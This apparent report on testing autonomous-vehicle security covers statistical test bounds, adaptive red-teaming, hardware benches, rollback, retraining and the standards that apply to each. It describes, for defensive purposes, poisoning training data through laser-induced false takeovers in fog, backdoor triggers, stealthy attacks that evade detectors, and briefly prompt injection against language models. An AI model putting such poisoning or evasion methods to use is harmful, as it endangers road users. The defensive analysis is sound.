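If n independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate comes from

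(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The bound p is about 1% for 300 runs and 26% for ten. A developer who wants a 1% bound for each of the 120 combinations therefore needs 300 × 120 = 36,000 runs. Matching runs without an attack, for each combination of condition and role, would add 7,200.

Simulating all 36,000 runs is feasible. At 100 seconds each, the length Chen and colleagues used, they take 1,000 hours, or about a day on 42 computers. Doing the same runs with real people would take 3,600 participants at ten runs each, far more than in any of the driver studies described earlier, and each person's ten runs would not be independent. The practical solution is to simulate the people in most runs and use real people for the combinations that look most dangerous, plus a few chosen at random in case the simulated people are misleading.

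To be 95% confident that all 120 combinations fail less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 775 runs of each without a failure, or 93,000 in total. Running each combination 300 times, or 36,000 runs in total, is not enough. If every combination really failed 1% of the time, about six of the 120 would still complete 300 runs without a failure.

The runs must also vary as real drives do, because repeating one identical simulation 300 times gives the same result each time. If a run fails and the developer changes the software, the count starts again for the new version.

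### Attackers who have seen the defence

The 1% bound applies only if future attacks come from the same mix as the tested ones. Suppose a phantom obstacle has 1,000 versions that differ in distance, speed and timing, and the defence fails on two of them. Then 300 random runs have a 55% chance of missing both. The bound would still be correct for a randomly chosen version, which has a 0.2% chance of working. But an attacker with a copy of the defence can try the versions one by one, find one that works after about 334 attempts on average, and then use it every time.

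*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures vulnerability by letting the attacker choose the most harmful attack for each situation, then averaging the harm over situations. Any fixed mix of the same attacks does at most this much harm on average, and may do far less.

A new defence also changes which attack works best. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers hidden instructions that mislead a language model, warns that tests with fixed attacks can overestimate how well a defence works, because a capable attacker will look for weaknesses in the defence itself. Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL with only fixed attacks.

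*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a program trained to produce false vehicle measurements close enough to normal ones to avoid a detector's alarm. It worked on recordings from a real heavy truck, in which neither the truck nor a detector could react. The researchers then ran the attack in real time on a hardware bench with a simulated truck under cruise control. Testing with large, obvious errors would have overstated the detector's performance.

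In adaptive red-team testing, a group of testers plays this attacker. The developer freezes a version of the software, gives the team a description of the defence and a copy to practise on, and limits the team's time and access. The team changes its attack after each result. When an attack works, the team repeats it on the bench and, if this is safe, on a track. After the developer fixes the weakness, the team attacks the fixed version, since the repair may have created another weakness.

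The team should measure its best attack's success rate in new runs, because the runs used to pick that attack will probably overstate the rate. If the team tries 1,000 attacks ten times each, and every attempt has a 10% chance of working, the best-scoring attack will probably work in about five of its ten runs.

Red-team testing can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that there are none, so a report that the team found nothing is hard to interpret unless it also gives the team's access, its time limit and how many attacks it tried. Teams should also attack several sensors together. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that most targeted a single sensor. They simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack and argue that it could create convincing phantom objects even when software compares data from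 the two sensors.

### From the test bench to the road

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the driving software runs on real vehicle hardware while another computer supplies simulated sensor signals. *FaultGene* (2026) uses this kind of test bench to delay sensor data, misalign sensors and flip individual bits in the processors. If the data arrive too late for the perception software to use, the bench counts them as lost frames. This can reveal a defence that works on a research computer but is too slow in the car.

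*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a three-stage test. The first stage alters recorded sensor data on an ordinary computer. The second replays the recordings on the vehicle's hardware and drops any alterations that take too long to compute. The third applies the remaining alterations to live sensor data while the vehicle drives.

Software can add artificial fog to a car's sensor data while the car drives on a clear, dry track. But this method is of little use for studying the driver, who still sees a clear road through the windscreen. It suits tests of remote operators better, because the software can add the same fog to their video. Testing drivers in fog requires a driving simulator, real fog or a chamber that can produce it.

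Few researchers use such equipment. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, counts 91 studies that used no hardware or didn't specify any. Eight used human driving controls, six used hardware-in-the-loop or similar test benches, and three used atmospheric chambers. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), only 27% of participants said they tested sensors.

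Track tests with real weather and real sensors can reveal problems the simulated signals left out, such as a wet lens or a longer braking distance. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* that a track can't reproduce the variety of public roads, and that cost limits how complex the tests can be. Testers should therefore choose track tests that check the simulator as well as the car. If a simulated car stops 5 metres before a soft dummy in fog and the real one hits it, the other simulated results in fog are doubtful too.

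For trials with people, *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with adjustable fog and 33 built-in attacks. It can connect to a simulator cockpit or a real vehicle, and it records eye movements, brain activity and takeovers. The short paper reports no results. It suggests comparing takeover rates to judge how well a system resists attack, but a low rate could also mean that drivers didn't notice the attacks.

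The trials should include long uneventful drives, false alarms and real attacks. Operators should also handle several vehicles at once, including during a surge in requests like the one in San Francisco.

### Limited release and rollback

A limited release puts the new version in a few cars at first, in a small area and in mild conditions. If 50 cars each make 40 left turns in fog without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate from those 2,000 turns is about 0.15%. At that rate, the whole fleet could still have about 6,000 failures in four million such turns. The limited release also won't reveal a backdoor unless somebody happens to show a car the trigger, and an attacker has good reason to wait until every car has the new version.

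Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release. The developer should decide beforehand what will halt the rollout, such as a certain number of needless stops in fog per 1,000 kilometres, because setting the limit afterwards makes it easy to explain away a bad week. The developer should also compare each rate with that of cars still running the old version in the same weather. Otherwise, a foggy month could look like a software fault.

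Rollback, which returns the cars to an earlier version, is quick only if the developer has kept that version, tested it with the current hardware and maps, and can install it while the cars are parked. An attacker might try to force a rollback to a version with a known security hole, so cars should accept an old version only with a fresh signed order, and should never accept a version that the developer has withdrawn for security reasons. If the old version has the same weakness as the current one, the developer can instead switch off automated driving in the affected conditions until the weakness is fixed.

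### Retraining as a new release

A retrained model can behave differently anywhere, even if the developer added only a few recordings of one junction, so it should go through the tests again, from the data checks onwards.

The developer can first hold back suspect interventions. A program could flag those that cluster at one place, conflict with another sensor or seem to have prevented nothing. Waiting a week or two before training on new interventions also helps, because braking under a particular bridge looks normal until 30 drivers have done it. A reviewer can then compare the recording with data the attacker probably couldn't reach.

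Like the filter for missing sensor data, such a program would also catch many honest interventions in fog. The developer can keep the suspect interventions, train one model with them and one without, and compare how the two drive. The interventions hardly matter if the models behave alike, and any differences show the developer which situations to examine.

For the comparison, the developer needs a fixed set of regression scenarios, which every new model must pass and no model may train on. The set should contain many examples of rare conditions, and the developer should keep the results for each condition separate. If ten of 10,000 scenarios involve fog and the new model fails five that the old one passed, the overall success rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Similarly, the overall success rate of Ren and colleagues' first retrained model rose while its results at cut-ins got worse.

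The old and new models should drive the same scenarios from the same starting points. Suppose the new model passes 30 foggy scenarios that the old one failed, but fails 15 that the old one passed. The net gain is 15, but someone should still examine each new failure. If five of them all involved the same roadside object, that would suggest a backdoor, or at least a strange gap in the training data.

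The developer also needs signed records that connect each model to its training data, software, test results and the people who approved it. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use these records to find which cars run a model trained on that supplier's data. Without them, the developer might roll the cars back to an earlier model trained on the same poisoned data.

### Measures that belong together

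A single measure is easy to improve in the wrong way.

| Measure | How it can improve while the system gets worse |
|---|---|
| Collisions | The car avoids them by stopping constantly |
| Attack success | The car treats anything unusual as an attack and refuses to drive |
| Takeovers | Drivers stop paying attention |
| Operator workload | The car stops asking for help when it needs it |
| False alarms | The developer raises the alarm threshold, so the car misses real attacks |
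| Time to a safe stop | The car brakes hard in its lane instead of reaching the hard shoulder |

Developers should report all six for each condition, attack and role, along with the number of runs and the share of journeys completed. They should measure time to a safe stop from the start of the problem until the car is stationary in a reasonably safe place, and report how many runs never end in such a stop.

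Chen and colleagues' results show how measuring only one type of accident can mislead. They tested a machine-learning program that takes over the controls when it detects an attack. Under the distance attack, it reduced collisions with the car ahead from 82.5% of drives to 1.7%. But lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, so the program prevented only about a third of accidents overall.

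Stopping too often can have a similar effect. Suppose that in 10,000 foggy approaches, one version of the software hits something four times and stops needlessly 200 times. A more cautious version hits something only once but stops needlessly 2,000 times. If another vehicle runs into the stopped car once in every 500 needless stops, the first version is involved in an average of 4.4 collisions and the cautious one in five. The cautious version would still score better in a test that counts only what the car itself hits. Neither total includes delays to other traffic, such as an ambulance stuck behind the stopped car.

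## What standards and regulators require

A manufacturer may have to run tests like these, depending on where it sells the car. In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, a system called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator investigates after sale if something seems wrong.

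Much of the detailed engineering guidance comes from voluntary standards published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A carmaker can still require its suppliers by contract to follow a standard, and an approval authority may accept compliance with one as evidence that a manufacturer has met a legal duty.

| Document | What the manufacturer has to show | Status in late 2026 |
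|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | The car is acceptably safe when nothing is broken but a sensor or program reaches its limits | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | It has looked for possible attacks and reduced the main risks | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Its AI components and their training data suit a safety-critical job | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Evidence supports its argument that a driverless vehicle is safe | Voluntary |
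| UN Regulation 155 | It manages cyber-risks throughout the vehicle's life | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU |
| UN Regulation 156 | It delivers software updates safely and securely | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU |
| UN Regulation 171 | Its assistance system keeps the driver engaged | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU |
| UN Regulation 185 | Its automated system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person | Adopted, but not yet in force |
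| UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving | The same as Regulation 185 | Adopted, but each country decides whether to make it law |

### Fog in one standard, attackers in another

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a working camera can't detect a lorry in fog. The developer classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. It must then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until few are likely to remain. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify that decision. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading instead of watching the road, but it excludes cyber-attacks.

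ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyber-attacks. Analysts list what an attacker could damage, trace the ways to reach it, and rate each attack by its harm and feasibility. The developer reduces the largest risks and keeps watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

An attack that needs fog can look minor in both the safety analysis and the security analysis. If fog alone makes a car detect a phantom obstacle once in 100,000 foggy drives, the safety team may reasonably accept that risk. The security team may consider a laser that creates the same phantom but rate the harm as low because it assumes clear weather, in which the driver can see that the road is empty. Neither team has then considered an attacker who waits for fog and uses the laser to create the phantom every time. The teams could catch this by comparing their analyses.

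ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and how the developer selects, labels and checks their training data. It mainly addresses errors in the data and weaknesses in the model, not deliberate poisoning.

UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer writes a safety case, which is a set of safety claims, each supported by arguments and evidence. For example, it might claim that the car stops safely when fog exceeds the car's operating limits, and support this with simulations and track tests. UL 4600 lists topics the safety case must address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of tests.

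ISO/TS 5083 has a wider scope than most of these documents. It gives guidance on Level 3 systems and on Level 4 systems, which do not need a driver to take over within their operational design domain. According to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles*, it covers design, testing and monitoring after release, and outlines cybersecurity considerations. It is also voluntary and exempts systems already in development when it was published.

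### Cybersecurity, updates and driver assistance

UN Regulation 155 (R155) makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of type approval. The manufacturer must show that it has processes for finding and reducing cyber-risks, including those from its suppliers, and that it has used these processes for the vehicle being approved. An annex lists threats to consider, such as attacks on company servers, forged satellite signals and interference with sensors. In the EU, R155 has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024.

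UN R155 doesn't define how anyone should manage the risk that a car accepts unauthorised requests from an operator whose own systems are under attack. The United Kingdom raised this problem in April 2026, in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. A robotaxi company that buys and operates cars is the manufacturer's customer, not its supplier. The UK suggests that manufacturers tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. A separate amendment to clarify R155's scope goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

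UN Regulation 156 (R156) requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, know which vehicles receive them, and assess whether an update affects a feature that an authority has approved. If an installation fails, the vehicle must restore its previous software or enter a safe state. These rules should stop intruders from installing their own software, but a poisoned model could still pass the security checks because the manufacturer signs and sends it.

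UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, as Tesla's FSD does. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, such a system assists the driver but never replaces them, so the driver remains responsible for control. The driver is therefore already legally in charge before braking for a phantom. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not.

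### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for systems that do all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum adopted the same requirements as two regulations because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada.

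Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the GTR as a non-binding template. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting some or all of it, but can decline by giving written reasons.

Sources disagree about when R185 takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date roughly one month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027. The British government also expected early 2027, so the later date is probably right.

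To get approval, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. After release, it must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. The cars must record safety-relevant data.

Some automated cars rely on a person as a fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, such a car must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

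Remote operators get much less attention. The text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal for its second version in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. A guidance document should help authorities interpret the rules consistently, but its earliest adoption date is March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

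### Remote operation in five jurisdictions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already sets binding EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The current version dates from March 2026. The 2022 rules allow a remote operator to assist a vehicle but not to drive it. Guidance from early 2025 covers remote management, and a later addendum covers the tests that authorities should run (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add R185 to its approval system.

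Germany has had a law on driverless operation since 2021. A "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. If the radio link fails or somebody gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. In the case of an intrusion, this requirement helps only if the vehicle detects it. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, for a trial period of five years.

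Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but almost all its provisions await secondary legislation (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2026, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*). According to Business Car, the government aims to have the regulations in place from the second half of 2027. It has asked for evidence on how to manage cyber-risks at remote operations centres (Shoosmiths, *Beyond the green light*), so the detailed duties of those centres are still undecided.

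The British government has also published ten draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). One requires self-driving vehicles to recognise weather conditions and keep safe margins. The draft leaves other parts of the framework to cover cyber resilience and the return of control to a person.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The UN vote didn't create one, since NHTSA would first have to write the GTR into US law. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes NHTSA's review of how 81 existing standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. NHTSA can also investigate defects, as it is doing with Tesla.

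According to NHTSA guidance, the federal government regulates vehicle design while the states regulate drivers and vehicle operation. Rules on remote operators therefore vary by state. California requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and requires the company to pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

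China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. A planned mandatory standard for automated driving will set more detailed requirements than the GTR for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026.

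In 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that call for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70, though its assistants only answer requests. A fixed ratio doesn't reflect how often cars need help, but an inspector can check it by counting staff and cars.

### One attack across the documents

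An attacker could use a laser on foggy mornings to create the phantom obstacle described earlier under the motorway bridge. If the manufacturer then trained its next model on the drivers' takeovers, the new version could brake under similar bridges in fog when nothing is there.

| Part of the case | Main documents | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | ISO 21448; R185 for automated driving | Whether an attacker could exploit it |
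| False lidar signal | R155; ISO/SAE 21434 | Whether to test the attack in fog |
| Driver's takeover | R171 or R185, depending on the system | Whether the recorded takeover is a good lesson |
| Training data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Deliberate poisoning; the document is also voluntary |
| Remote operator, if the car asks for help | National rules; R155 in part | How secure the operator's own systems must be |
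| Software update | R156 | A genuine update that contains a bad lesson |

The training data have the weakest protection. R155 covers attacks on a manufacturer's servers, but an attacker can corrupt the data without touching them. Encryption and signatures would not detect this, because the car records what its sensors measured and what the driver did, and the manufacturer stores the recording correctly.

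The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning attacks on high-risk AI systems, but this duty doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

None of the documents described here prescribes a test that combines the fog, the false signal, the driver and the retraining. R185 comes closest among the UN rules, because its safety case has to cover the whole automated system. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Fog on a motorway is clearly foreseeable, but it is less clear whether an assessor would consider a laser attack timed for fog foreseeable. The assessor would also have to ask what the manufacturer does with the recordings afterwards.

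A manufacturer could therefore satisfy separate auditors for cybersecurity, updates and driving safety without anyone checking how false takeovers affect the next model. An approval authority could close much of this gap without a new law by asking for a single safety argument that covers recording, filtering, retraining and updating.

### Process rules or fixed tests?

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*).

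A recital in the EU's 2022 rules, on EUR-Lex, explains that automated systems are so complex that manufacturers' documents must supplement the tests. No list of tests could cover every junction, type of weather or strange object. A developer could also train a car to pass a published test. If the test always used a pedestrian crossing from the left in fog with 50 metres of visibility, the car might pass it and still miss a cyclist coming from the right.

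Crash rates are also hard to use for approval. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Britain has about one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated system does no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. A hundred trial cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to drive that far, and any major software change would make the earlier miles less relevant as evidence. The department adds that collision figures arrive too late to inform authorisation.

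Process rules also apply after the sale. A manufacturer with a good monitoring system can find problems that no test covered, and it can comply using sensors newer than the rules. AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based over prescriptive requirements for the GTR. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that the regulation is "not a compromise on safety".

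The critics' best argument is that a manufacturer writes its own safety case and benefits if the authority accepts it. If its engineers never thought of an attack in fog, the safety case won't cover one, and an assessor may not think of it either. With a specified test, every manufacturer faces the same problem, and outsiders can compare the results.

The standard of a "competent and careful human driver" makes this problem worse because people can interpret it in different ways. Wallace of Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, argues in Collision Repair Mag that such a comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". Participants in the British government's research often found the phrase ambiguous. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies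 could therefore both claim to meet the standard after comparing their vehicles with different drivers.

Fixed tests can also reveal a lot with little effort. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, automatic brakes helped much less when they relied on attacked data instead of their own sensor. An authority could find a difference that large in a few dozen runs, without reviewing the manufacturer's account of its safety culture.

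Regulators already use such tests for simpler systems. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, specifies speeds, distances and pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness. It doesn't require tests in fog, and a car that passes could still fail in the conditions that caused the Tesla crashes.

The two approaches are compatible, and the critics seem right that process rules need a minimum set of common tests. The UN rules leave some room for them. Amendments proposed shortly before the vote refer to confirmatory track tests and require manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A regulator could publish the types of test but wait until the day of the test to choose the fog density, the position of the phantom and the moment of the takeover request, so manufacturers can't train for one exact drive.

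Authorities would also need a facility that can produce fog on demand, and their own security testers to look for attacks that even a varied test leaves out.
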